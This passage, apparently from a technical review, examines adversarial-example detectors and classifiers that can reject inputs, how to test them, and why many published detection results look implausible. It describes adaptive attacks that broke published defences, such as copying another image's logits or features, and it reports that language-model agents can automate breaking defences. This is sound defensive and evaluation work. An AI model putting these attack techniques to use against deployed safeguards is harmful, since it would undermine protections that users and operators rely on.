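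Some known limits on robust classifiers carry over to detectors. For example, on certain artificial tasks every classifier with high clean accuracy must have a large robust error at ε. The first theorem implies that every detector with the same clean accuracy must have at least that error at 2ε, since a better detector would yield a classifier that violates the limit. The paper prints ε/2 here, which doesn't follow from the theorem. Results about the extra training data that robustness requires also carry over, but results about computing time do not, because the constructions take so long.

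### Fourteen detectors and what they implied

Tramèr used the first theorem to check whether published detection results were plausible. If a detector does well at ε, it implies a classifier that does equally well at ε/2, and researchers know much more about how good classifiers are. The audit covered 14 detectors whose papers gave enough figures for the bound

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (clean error + false rejection rate + share of attacks missed).

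For instance, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a clean error of 5% on CIFAR-10, a false rejection rate of at most 20%, and a miss rate of at most 19% at an L2 budget of 4. These figures imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget. The bound can count the same image more than once, so the implied accuracy may be even higher.

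For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was far better than any that existed at the time. Robust classifiers have since improved, so the comparison needs newer figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack at 8/255. The most robust, by Amini and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, perhaps because it used an older version of the leaderboard. Robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so no network on the *VanillaBench* list can have a robust accuracy above 75.28% at a budget larger than 8/255.

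The table applies this to three of the audited detectors, by Lee and colleagues (2018), Li and colleagues (2019) and Roth and colleagues (2019). All three used CIFAR-10 and L∞ budgets.

| Detector | ε | Accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at ε/2 in the audit | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% | at most 75.28% |
| Li and colleagues | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% | at most 75.28% |
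| Roth and colleagues | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% | at least 79% |

The first two results still look too good to be true, and the real gap is probably much wider than the table suggests, because the 75.28% figure is for a smaller budget. Roth and colleagues' detector passes, but this only means that its figures are plausible. The results for a fourth detector, by Ma and Liu (2019), imply a classifier with 96% robust accuracy at 2/255. No network on Bunzel's CIFAR-10 list for L∞ attacks is that accurate even without an attack, as the highest clean accuracy is 95.23%.

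Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks that ignored the rejection rule. A few tried adaptive attacks, but these were too weak. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues' results implied at least 74% accuracy at an L2 budget of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often replace the input with a genuine image of another class. Stronger attacks had already broken several of the audited detectors.

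The same check works on more recent defences. Lapid and colleagues' retrained detector missed about 1% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with a false rejection rate of 5%. This implies a classifier whose robust accuracy at 8/255 is 94% minus the clean error of the network behind the detector. That accuracy would exceed the 2026 record unless the network misclassified almost 19% of clean images. CPR, which rejects inputs near a decision boundary, passes the check. Its 57.1% at 8/255 implies a classifier with 57.1% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% in the audit.

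### Could slow classifiers be more robust?

Someone defending one of these detectors could object that the implied classifier is too slow to run. Robust classification may be easy with unlimited computing time, in which case it would be unremarkable for a detector to imply that a slow robust classifier exists.

Tramèr replies that, as far as anyone knows, robust classification is limited by data rather than computing power. On one artificial task with normally distributed classes, learning a robust classifier provably takes more training examples, however much computing power is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the errors come from failing to generalise to new ones. The implied classifier also uses its extra computing time only when classifying inputs, with a detector that has already been trained, which should help less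 than unlimited time for training.

Some artificial tasks do require enormous computation for robust classification. Tramèr doubts that ordinary photographs are like this, because people recognise slightly altered photographs quickly. That seems right, but it is an argument about what is likely, and Tramèr grants that nobody knows whether slow inference could help. A detector that fails the check might still be sound, but that would imply an unreported breakthrough in robust classification. A strong adaptive attack is a good way to test for one.

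### Choosing how much to reject

The second theorem rejects everything within ε/2 of a decision boundary. Chen and colleagues generalise it by rejecting everything within δε, where δ is between 0 and 1. Their error measure R(α) also counts rejections within αε of the clean image. If g is the original classifier and f the one that rejects, the theorem is

R(α) for f ≤ S(ε′) for g, where ε′ = max( (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε ).

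The proof shows that whenever f fails on an image x of class y, g gives a wrong answer somewhere within ε′ of x. There are two ways for f to fail:

- It rejects or mislabels some x′ within αε. If it rejects x′, then g changes its answer within δε of x′. At least one of the two answers isn't y, and both occur within (α + δ)ε of x. If f mislabels x′, so does g.
- It accepts some x″ within ε and mislabels it. Then g gives the same wrong class to everything within δε of x″. Moving from x″ a distance of δε straight towards x leads to a point that still has the wrong class and is at most (1 − δ)ε from x. (If x is closer to x″ than δε, g already gets x wrong.)

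Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but these steps work for any number of classes. If α = 0 and δ = 1/2, both terms equal ε/2, so T(ε) for f is at most S(ε/2) for g, which is Tramèr's second theorem.

When α is above zero, the best δ is (1 − α)/2, which makes the two terms equal. Then ε′ is (1 + α)ε/2.

| α | Best δ | ε′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5ε |
| 1/4 | 3/8 | 0.625ε |
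| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.75ε |
| 1 | 0 | ε |

The factor of two therefore depends on not counting rejections of altered images as errors. As more of these rejections count as errors, the guaranteed gain shrinks, and at α = 1 it is best never to reject.

A fixed δ can still do well over a range of α. Chen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that gets every clean image right and has no boundary closer than 3ε/4 to any of them. With δ = 1/4, R(α) is zero for every α up to 1/2. The classifier without rejection fails on every image whose boundary is between 3ε/4 and ε away. Rejection therefore helps more when more images are in that band, and doesn't help at all when none are.

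The paper also calls the bound tight, because for every α it constructs data on which no classifier, with or without rejection, can do better. In this data, two images of different classes are so close together that any answer for an image between them is an error for one or the other. But g makes the same share of errors on this data at every distance from 0 to ε, so the example is weak evidence about what rejection can do on real images.

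### The cost in clean accuracy

Clean accuracy falls faster as the rejection region widens when more clean images lie near the boundary. Suppose a classifier computes one score for each image. Scores in each class are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 2 for class A and −2 for class B. The boundary is at 0, and an attacker can shift any score by up to 1.5. The classifier rejects scores closer to 0 than a chosen width.

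| Width | δ | Clean images wrong or rejected | Accepted error possible | T(1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.375 | 1/4 | 5.2% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| 0.75 | 1/2 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 1.125 | 3/4 | 19.1% | 5.2% | 19.1% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 30.9% | 2.3% | 30.9% |

T is lowest at δ = 1/2, as expected from the theorem. Its minimum, 10.6%, equals the robust error of the classifier without rejection when the attacker's budget is halved to 0.75.

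The two middle columns correspond to the nominal and adversarial errors of Al Makdah and colleagues, and they move in opposite directions, as their theorem implies. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If a false rejection is as bad as an error and forced rejections do no harm, adding a rejection region of width 0.75 lowers the overall error only when an attacker alters more than about 29% of the images. A much narrower region, or none, would be better for a system that is rarely attacked.

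The loss of clean accuracy is also large for real networks. Applied to the most robust network on Bunzel's list, the second theorem gives a detector with 75.28% robust accuracy at 16/255. Its clean accuracy would also be 75.28%, so it would reject 18.3% of clean images that the network classifies correctly. This helps explain why CPR uses a far smaller radius on CIFAR-10, equivalent to a δ of about 0.18 at 8/255.

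### Certified rejection

The certifiers described earlier replace the exhaustive search with a proof. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) compute a region that contains every set of activations an attacker could produce. If the whole region leads to the same class, no attack can change the answer. Rejecting every input that fails this check is guaranteed to catch all adversarial examples within the budget, but it may also reject some clean images.

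Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes less computation. It gives each pixel a range of possible values and works out a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. These ranges become wider than necessary because IBP treats the units in a layer as independent. For example, suppose two units both equal a pixel whose value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

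*Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) extended IBP to networks with an extra reject class. To rule out an accepted error, the certifier has to show that for every altered image and every wrong class k, the true class or the reject class scores at least as high as k. Which of the two does so may vary between images. Suppose the attacker can move a quantity t anywhere from −1 to 1 by changing the image, the true class leads k by 1 − 2t, and the reject class leads k by 1 + 2t. Each lead is negative at one end of the range, so neither is enough alone. But their average is always 1, so at least one of them is always positive and k can never win. The certifier therefore looks for a weighted average of the leads that never falls below zero.

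*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) uses several reject classes. It illustrates the benefit with clean data clustered around 0 and attacks clustered around −10 and 10. A single linear reject score can cut off only one side, which leaves an error of about 34%. With two scores, the error falls below 1%. An extra layer could combine the scores into one reject class, but it would also make the IBP ranges looser. With ten reject classes and no correction, several learned to catch the same attacks, and the network did worse than with one. Baharlouei and colleagues fixed this with a training penalty for reject classes that contribute too little.

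The table shows their CIFAR-10 comparison. Verified error is the share of images for which the certifier couldn't rule out an error or, for networks that can reject, an accepted error. IBP-CROWN combines IBP with tighter linear bounds. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean error, 8/255 | Verified error, 8/255 | Clean error, 16/255 | Verified error, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, no rejection | 50.51 | 68.44 | 68.97 | 78.12 |
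| IBP-CROWN, no rejection | 54.02 | 66.94 | 66.06 | 76.80 |
| One reject class | 55.60 | 63.63 | 66.37 | 67.92 |
| Several reject classes | 56.72 | 61.45 | 66.25 | 64.57 |
| Several, with a tighter verifier | 56.72 | 57.55 | 66.25 | 62.81 |

One reject class lowers the verified error by about 3 points at 8/255 and 9 points at 16/255, compared with IBP-CROWN. Several classes lower it by another 2 or 3 points. The further improvement in the last row comes from the verifier, since the networks are the same as in the row above. That row needs some caution because Baharlouei and colleagues report that PGD succeeded on 60.29% of images at 8/255 for a network with nearly the same clean error. This is higher than the row's verified error, which should be an upper bound on the success rate of any attack, so the two figures must describe different networks or measure different things.

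Tramèr points out that certified results closely match the factor of two. In his table, Sheikholeslami and colleagues' network, which can reject inputs, has a certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255. (Their verified error of 63.63% makes it nearer 36%.) The best certified classifier without rejection that Tramèr considered has 39% at 4/255. When both budgets are doubled, certified accuracy is 32% with rejection at 16/255 and 33% without it at 8/255. At the same budget of 8/255, rejection therefore raises certified accuracy from 33% to 37%, close to the 39% that the second theorem would give a detector with unlimited time.

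Two things make this match less convincing. Tramèr grants that unlimited time clearly helps with certification, because a slow enough certifier could check every input. The measures also seem to differ. In the row for several reject classes at 16/255, the verified error is lower than the clean error, which can happen only if rejecting a clean image counts as a clean error but not as a verified one. T(ε) counts it as both. If Sheikholeslami and colleagues also left rejected clean images out of the verified error, their network's accuracy by Tramèr's measure could be well below 37%.

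### A different kind of guarantee

*Provable Adversarial Detection* offers a different kind of guarantee. Its detector rounds each pixel to a neighbouring prime number, and a secret bit determines whether it rounds up or down. With two decimal places, a pixel of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so it rounds to 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares the image's neighbours among the rounded images with its neighbours in a network's feature space, and rejects the image if the two neighbourhoods have very different shapes.

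The main theorem gives a lower bound on how much clean and adversarial images differ in this comparison. It holds with a stated probability and under assumptions about how the network's features behave. The bound can be zero, in which case it doesn't guarantee any difference. Unlike IBP, the theorem doesn't certify that a particular image is safe from every attack within a budget.

One of the supporting results is false as stated. It implies that a pixel of 0.38 keeps its rounded value under any change of up to 0.01. But lowering the pixel by 0.005 gives 0.375, which the method first truncates to 37. Since 37 is already prime, the method outputs 0.37, even if the secret bit had rounded the original pixel up to 0.41.

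In tests, the detector was 84–90% accurate against adaptive attackers who knew the design but not the secret bits. The tests covered only particular attacks, so the results don't limit how well a better attack could do.

### ABSTAIN in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, a certification method from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), also has an output called ABSTAIN, but it differs from the rejection option discussed here. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. The certified L2 distance grows with that class's share of the votes. Because the method estimates this share from a limited number of noisy copies, it returns ABSTAIN when the vote is too close to be statistically reliable.

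Suppose 60 of 100 noisy copies get class A and 40 get class B. If the two classes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5.7% of the time, so a method that tolerates an error rate of 0.1% abstains. If 600 of 1,000 copies of the same image get class A from the same network, the method answers A, because a split that uneven would happen by chance far less than 0.1% of the time. Drawing more samples would not make a confidence threshold or CPR accept an image, because those rules reject based on the network's outputs.

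The two kinds of rejection overlap when the votes are almost exactly tied, since no practical number of samples would settle the answer. An attacker can therefore force an ABSTAIN by moving an image towards a tie. Certified accuracy for smoothing normally counts ABSTAIN as an error, so it isn't comparable with T(ε).

### When rejection helps more

Tramèr's theorems assume an attacker who can reach any input within a fixed distance and a defender who judges each input separately. Rejection can help much more if either assumption changes.

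*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can move an image's features any distance, but only within a random subspace such as a single line. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, every classifier without rejection is vulnerable to this attacker, while a nearest-neighbour classifier with a rejection threshold can resist. A classifier that always answers must assign a class to every direction, however far the features move from the training data. At least one class gets no more than half of the directions, so moving the features of that class's images far enough in a random direction changes the answer about half the time.

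The nearest-neighbour classifier rejects any input farther than τ from every training example. To cause an accepted error, the attacker's line has to pass within τ of an example from a wrong class. For an example at distance r in n dimensions, the chance of this is at most (τ/r)ⁿ⁻¹. With 31 dimensions and τ half of r, the chance is less than one in a billion. Even with 50,000 such examples, the attacker's total chance is below one in 20,000. The result depends heavily on the attacker not choosing the direction, but a gradient attack chooses a good one.

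Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop the limit on the attacker altogether and give the defender more information instead. The attacker may replace test images with anything at all, but the defender sees the whole batch of unlabelled test images before answering. Learning theorists call this the transductive setting. The method works like this:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled training images.
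2. Look for another classifier that agrees with h on the training images but disagrees with it on many of the accepted test images.
3. If there is one, reject the test images on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and let h label the images that remain.

The guarantee assumes that some classifier in the family the method searches labels every image correctly. This true classifier agrees with h on the training images, so if h still made many errors on the accepted test images, the two would disagree there and the method would not have stopped. The method accepts most clean images, because classifiers that agree on enough training images also tend to agree on new images from the same source. With n training and n test images, both the error rate and the false rejection rate are of order √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors, where d measures how rich the family of classifiers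 is. With d = 100 and a million images of each kind, √(d/n) is 1%.

No classifier that always answers could have such a guarantee, because the attacker could fill the batch with images unlike anything in the training data, for which the training labels don't determine the right answer. The guarantee doesn't contradict Tramèr's theorems, because there is no distance to halve and the rejection rule depends on the whole batch. But finding the disagreeing classifier in step 2 is very hard for deep networks, so a defender can only approximate the method.

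In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) combine the two lines of work by applying Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier in the transductive setting. They prove that this reduces the number of training examples needed for robustness. The construction is also too slow to run, but it led them to a practical version with better robust accuracy than earlier defences under AutoAttack and a strong attack designed for transductive defences. They note that Goldwasser and colleagues' approach did poorly with deep networks under the second attack. Both methods need a batch of test images, so they can work for a photo library, which can collect images before labelling them, but not for a self-driving car, which has to respond to each road sign as it appears.

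## How to test a classifier that rejects

An attack experiment gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. How close this limit is to the truth depends on how well the tester searched, and a rejection rule adds new ways to search badly. A tester can avoid most of them by working in this order:

1. State the threat model.
2. Fix the rejection threshold on clean validation images.
3. Report clean accuracy and false rejections.
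4. Attack the whole system with objectives that fit its rejection rule.
5. Take the worst result for each image over all attacks.
6. Plot robustness against the budget and against the threshold.

### Before the attack

Testing starts with the threat model because the attacker's goal can change the result more than the choice of attack does. For the 1,000 images in the earlier example, robust accuracy was 60% if only accepted errors counted as failures and 20% if forced rejections counted too, so a tester who chose the goal after seeing the results could report the higher figure.

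The validation images that set the threshold should be separate from both the training and the test images. If the tester moves the threshold after seeing attacked images, it will be fitted to those attacks. When the target rejection rate is small, the tester should also allow for chance. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026), which presents a detector for the image classifier CLIP, uses a rule that aims to reject at most 0.1% of clean images and accepts a 5% risk that the true rate is higher. With 50,000 validation images, 0.1% is 50 images, but a threshold that rejects 50 of them would have a true rate above 0.1% about half the time. The rule therefore sets a threshold that rejects only 38. It needs at least 2,995 validation images for a target rate of 0.1%, or 59 for a target rate of 5%.

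A threshold set on validation images guarantees the target rejection rate for clean images only if later images come from the same source. In one of Wan and Yang's tests, a detector meant to reject 0.5% of clean images, with its threshold set on ImageNet, rejected 57% of clean satellite images. Resetting the threshold on satellite images lowered this to 0.2%, but the share of attacks detected also fell, from 84% to 29%.

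An evaluation should report the shares of all clean images that the classifier accepts and labels correctly, accepts and labels incorrectly, and rejects. Reporting only a low error rate on accepted images can hide a large number of rejections.

A randomised classifier also needs repeated runs on each clean image. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested one that misclassified unaltered MNIST images 5–10% of the time (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits the same unaltered image 14 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one error.

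### Running and combining the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues call an attack's loss function consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy isn't consistent for a classifier that rejects, because it doesn't account for the rejection rule. Even an attack that finds the highest possible loss can return an image the classifier rejects, when another image would have been accepted and misclassified. AutoAttack's objectives don't account for the rejection rule either, and AutoAttack overstated CPR's robust accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

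The gap can be much larger for a weak defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests JPEG compression as protection for AI agents that look at web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker took it into account. JPEG compression has no rejection rule, but the same applies to detectors.

Combining attacks correctly also takes some care. Wan and Yang ran the same attacks past several detectors, none of which the attacks tried to evade. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on the classifier that each detector caught:

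| Detector | AutoAttack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | 0.26 | 0.10 | 53.91 |
| CSR | 98.99 | 98.79 | 18.55 |
| TTP | 99.64 | 99.77 | 59.08 |
| VoteAlign | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.48 |

CSR looks nearly perfect when tested only with AutoAttack, but 81% of attacks get past it when the loss is changed to DLR. AutoAttack includes a DLR attack, but it runs its later attacks only on images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified, so most of its adversarial images come from the cross-entropy attack. This saves time when every misclassification is a success. With a detector, the tester has to run every attack on every image and submit each result to the whole system. An image counts as broken if any attack produces a misclassification that the system accepts, even partway through the search. Averaging CSR's three detection rates would give 72%, which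 is far too generous because an attacker can choose the attack that works best.

The final step is to draw the curves. If the measured robust accuracy rises with the budget, as it did for Lapid and colleagues' detector, the search missed some successful attacks.

If the classifier rejects inputs below a confidence threshold, the tester can use one set of attacks for every threshold, provided each search uses the whole budget. The tester records the highest wrong-class confidence found for each image. If three images reach 0.97, 0.85 and 0.55, the attacker can break one of them at a threshold of 0.9, two at 0.8 and all three at 0.5. If a separate detector rejects inputs, the tester should repeat the attack at several thresholds, because the best balance between fooling the classifier and evading the detector depends on the threshold. If forced rejections matter, the tester also needs the curve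 R(α) and attacks that aim to cause rejections.

### Thirteen defences that failed adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, whereas almost none had in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. This shows that an adaptive test can easily be too weak. It is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general, because the team chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, though they reported on all they chose. They offered their code or adversarial examples to the designers of each defence, and all who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

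One of the thirteen is the detector by Roth and colleagues from 2019. It adds random noise to an image and checks whether the predicted class keeps its lead over the others. If z is the vector of logits, k the predicted class and i another class, the detector computes

drop = (z_k(x) − z_i(x)) − average of (z_k(x + noise) − z_i(x + noise)),

and rejects the image if the drop is too large for any i. The designers expected adversarial images to be less stable under noise than clean ones. Here is how different attacks might fare with a threshold of 1, using invented numbers:

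| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Accepted |
| PGD | 30.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | Rejected |
| Smallest perturbation | 0.1 | −3.0 | 3.1 | Rejected |
| Logits copied from a clean image | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 | Accepted error |

PGD gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead, which noise can shrink a lot. A minimum-distance attack stops so close to the boundary that noise changes the prediction. Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which ran PGD on an average over many noisy copies of the image. This makes the classifier choose the wrong class under noise as well, but it still produces an abnormally large lead, and the attack rarely succeeded.

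Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for an image whose logits resemble those of an ordinary image from another class. They picked a clean image x_t from that class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖².

On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks, compared with the 71.4% reported in the original paper. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because each extra test can also reject clean images, so the designers had to loosen the thresholds. Averaging the new objective over noisy copies reduced detection to 0%, which is below the detector's rejection rate on clean images.

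This was one of the few detectors whose figures had looked plausible compared with those of classifiers at half the distance, so a result can pass that check and still be badly wrong. Tramèr and colleagues expect copying logits to work less well against an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are harder to control. Their result therefore doesn't rule out using the same noise test with a more robust network.

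Their successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They started with gradient descent on the whole defence and added complications only when it failed, because the cause of a failure is easier to find in a simple attack. One defence preprocessed the image with a kind of Fourier compression, so they included the compression in the gradient computation. The attack then had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

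Finding the component that most affects a defence's decisions also helps. A classifier by Li and colleagues combined three networks, four score terms, random sampling and a detector. Only one of the four terms differed much between classes, and attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5%. The detector caught only 10% of the resulting images on CIFAR-10 and 20% on MNIST, even though the attack had not targeted it. A second attack, which copied the internal features of a clean image from another class, fooled both the classifier and the detector on every CIFAR-10 image. When the features match, any values a detector computes from them also match.

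### Signs that an attack has failed

A defence by Verma and Swami was still nearly 40% accurate at an L∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier that always answers can be right for only one class, or about 10% of the images in a dataset with ten equal classes. Verma and Swami cited the steep fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the defence did mask gradients, because its accuracy didn't reach zero. The code took a logarithm in a way that made the gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable steps, changed the loss, attacked each wrong class separately and used five random starts, which reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from a reported 57% to under 5%.

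The grey image is a weaker test for a classifier that rejects, because the classifier may reject grey images. The value of 1 − T(ε) has to be zero only at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker substitute a genuine image of another class. This is twice the budget needed for the grey image, consistent with Tramèr's theorem.

Another warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values survive, so the loss forms many small plateaus, and the gradient on one plateau doesn't show where to find a better one. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, which reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. Transfer attacks are a poor substitute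 for attacks that query the target because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best typically succeed less than half the time. They therefore can't refute a claim of 40% robust accuracy.

If more steps or restarts don't help, the search may have converged, or it may be stuck. The loss helps to distinguish the two, because in a working search it should improve fairly steadily before levelling off. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD against k-Winners-Take-All for 400 steps instead of 40, the loss jumped around, and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance.

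If running an attack for more steps lowers the classifier's accuracy, the earlier result was too high. Pang and colleagues tested a diverse ensemble of networks with three similar gradient attacks of only 10 steps each. The attack that starts at the original image tended to beat PGD, which differs only in starting from a random point. The ensemble also had 30.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.02, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues suspected from both results that the attacks hadn't converged. Running each attack from several random points can raise its success rate by 10 percentage points or more.

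### From detection rates to robust error

Many papers on detectors report only an AUC, which averages over all thresholds, while a deployed system uses just one. Suppose detector A scores 90% of attacked images above every clean image and the other 10% below every clean image. Detector B scores every attacked image above 90% of the clean images and below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.90. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, A misses 10% of the attacks and B misses all of them.

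A detection rate at a fixed threshold is more useful than an AUC, but the tested attacks may not be the strongest. If a detector catches 90% of the images from each of five attacks, an attacker who tries all five can break anywhere from 10% of the images, if all five get past the detector on the same images, to 50%, if they succeed on different ones. Neither an AUC nor a detection rate includes the classifier's errors on clean images.

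Tramèr's audit bounds T(ε) by the sum of the clean error, the false rejection rate and the miss rate (the share of attacks that the detector accepts). The bound holds only if all three are measured at the same threshold. For Raghuram and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector, the sum was 5% + 20% + 19% = 44%, which gave a claimed robust accuracy of at least 56%. If all the clean errors and missed attacks fell on images that the system also rejects when clean, the total error would be only 20% and the accuracy 80%. A tester can remove this uncertainty by counting the images that fail in at least one of the three ways. Tramèr asks future papers on detectors to report that number.

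The 56% is based on the published figures, and the true accuracy may be lower because the 19% miss rate was measured on a limited set of attacks. If a better attack got past the detector 60% of the time, the same calculation would give a guaranteed accuracy of only 15%.

### Can the attacks be automated?

A language model can automate much of the work of adapting an attack to a defence, because it can read the defence's code, write an attack for it and revise the attack after each failure. Tramèr and colleagues, who did this work themselves, concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence. They were right that no single attack they used would have broken all thirteen defences they studied.

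In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well such agents do this. They started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. They got the code working for only 46 of these papers, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. The agent gets the code, a working version of the classifier, an L∞ budget and 1,000 images to alter. It breaks a defence if it lowers accuracy below half the clean accuracy.

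Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defences but a much smaller share of the 51 real ones. The paper by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gives the number of real defences it broke as 9 in one place and 6 in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the course defences and 11 of the real ones. A later version of the paper adds Claude Opus 4, which broke 79% of the course defences and 30% of the real ones. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%.

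Most of the failures had little to do with designing attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a usable forward pass from 31 of the 51 real defences and useful gradients from 22. It made a single-step attack work on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Models have become much better at programming since 2025, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. The failures closest to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind came later, when the gradient pointed in a useless direction and the agent didn't find a way around it.

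*Claudini* (2026) lets agents invent attack algorithms. The agents received a library of existing attacks with their past results, proposed a new one, tested it and added it to the library. The resulting algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods, although the agents did significantly worse without the library. The algorithms attacked language models, so the result is only indirect evidence about image classifiers. Still, the claim that a person has to adapt the attack looks much weaker than it did in 2020.

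A tester can use an agent as one more attacker and include the images it produces when taking the worst result for each original image. The automatic success check has to require that the classifier accept the image and misclassify it. Otherwise the agent may learn to produce rejections, which also lower accuracy. The benchmark's success criterion is also too lenient for measuring robustness. Lowering a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 44% counts as a success, but a better attack might lower it to zero.

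### Two recent detectors

*VoteAlign* and Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, both report detection rates or accuracies above 99%. Here is how their main experiments compare with the protocol:

| Step | FeatureLens | VoteAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Named attacks; none takes the detector into account | Full access to the classifier, L∞ budget of 3/255; the attack ignores the detector |
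| Threshold | Not tied to a target false rejection rate | Set on 50,000 separate clean images |
| Clean images | Included in overall accuracy | 27 of 100,000 rejected |
| Attacks fitted to the rejection rule | None | None |
| Combining attacks | One result per attack | One result per attack |
| Curves | Four perturbation sizes in one test | Detection against false rejections at one budget |

FeatureLens computes 51 numbers from an image, most of which describe its frequencies and the direction and strength of its edges. A small classifier then decides whether the image is adversarial. This makes the detector fast and independent of the network it protects. Yang and colleagues trained the detector on one attack and tested it on others, a step that many papers omit. Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when the training and test attacks were the same, but sometimes much lower when they differed.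 One version, trained on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on the DAmageNet collection, had an accuracy of 86.17% even though its AUC was 0.992.

Half of the test images were clean, so the detector's accuracy implies that its false rejection rate and miss rate average 13.83% and sum to 27.66%. The claimed robust accuracy against this one source of attacks is therefore at least 72.34% minus the clean error of the classifier the detector protects. The paper states that DAmageNet was used only for testing, but its tables include detectors trained on DAmageNet.

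Yang and colleagues support the method with a theorem that a linear classifier can separate a clean image from its altered version if their features differ enough. In the proof, the classifier's weights are the difference between the two images' features. This construction works for any two distinct points, but it requires knowing both images and gives a different classifier for every pair, so the theorem doesn't show that one detector can separate all clean images from all altered ones.

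An adaptive attack could change the predicted class while keeping the 51 features close to those of the original image. Many of these features are smooth functions of the pixels, so a gradient search can control them directly, and histograms have smooth approximations. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values, so matching 51 numbers still leaves many ways to change it. The results on images designed to make chatbots misbehave also suggest that smaller changes are harder to detect, since accuracy was 98.20% with no limit on the perturbation but 86.82% with a limit of 16/255.

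VoteAlign follows the first half of the protocol unusually well. Its threat model is explicit, its threshold comes from separate images, and its false rejection rate has an upper confidence limit of 0.037%. In five tests, it detected 99.48% to 100% of the successful attacks. Wan and Yang accurately say that their evidence covers attacks aimed at the classifier.

The reported figures allow a rough estimate of robust accuracy. Of 5,000 test images, the network classified 3,066 correctly before PGD and incorrectly afterwards, so its clean accuracy is at least 61.3%. The five attacks together got past the detector on at most 18 images, which implies a robust accuracy with rejection of about 61% at 3/255 for a network without adversarial training. This figure is suspect because the best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's audit had 55% at 1/255, a smaller perturbation, although classifiers have improved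 since then.

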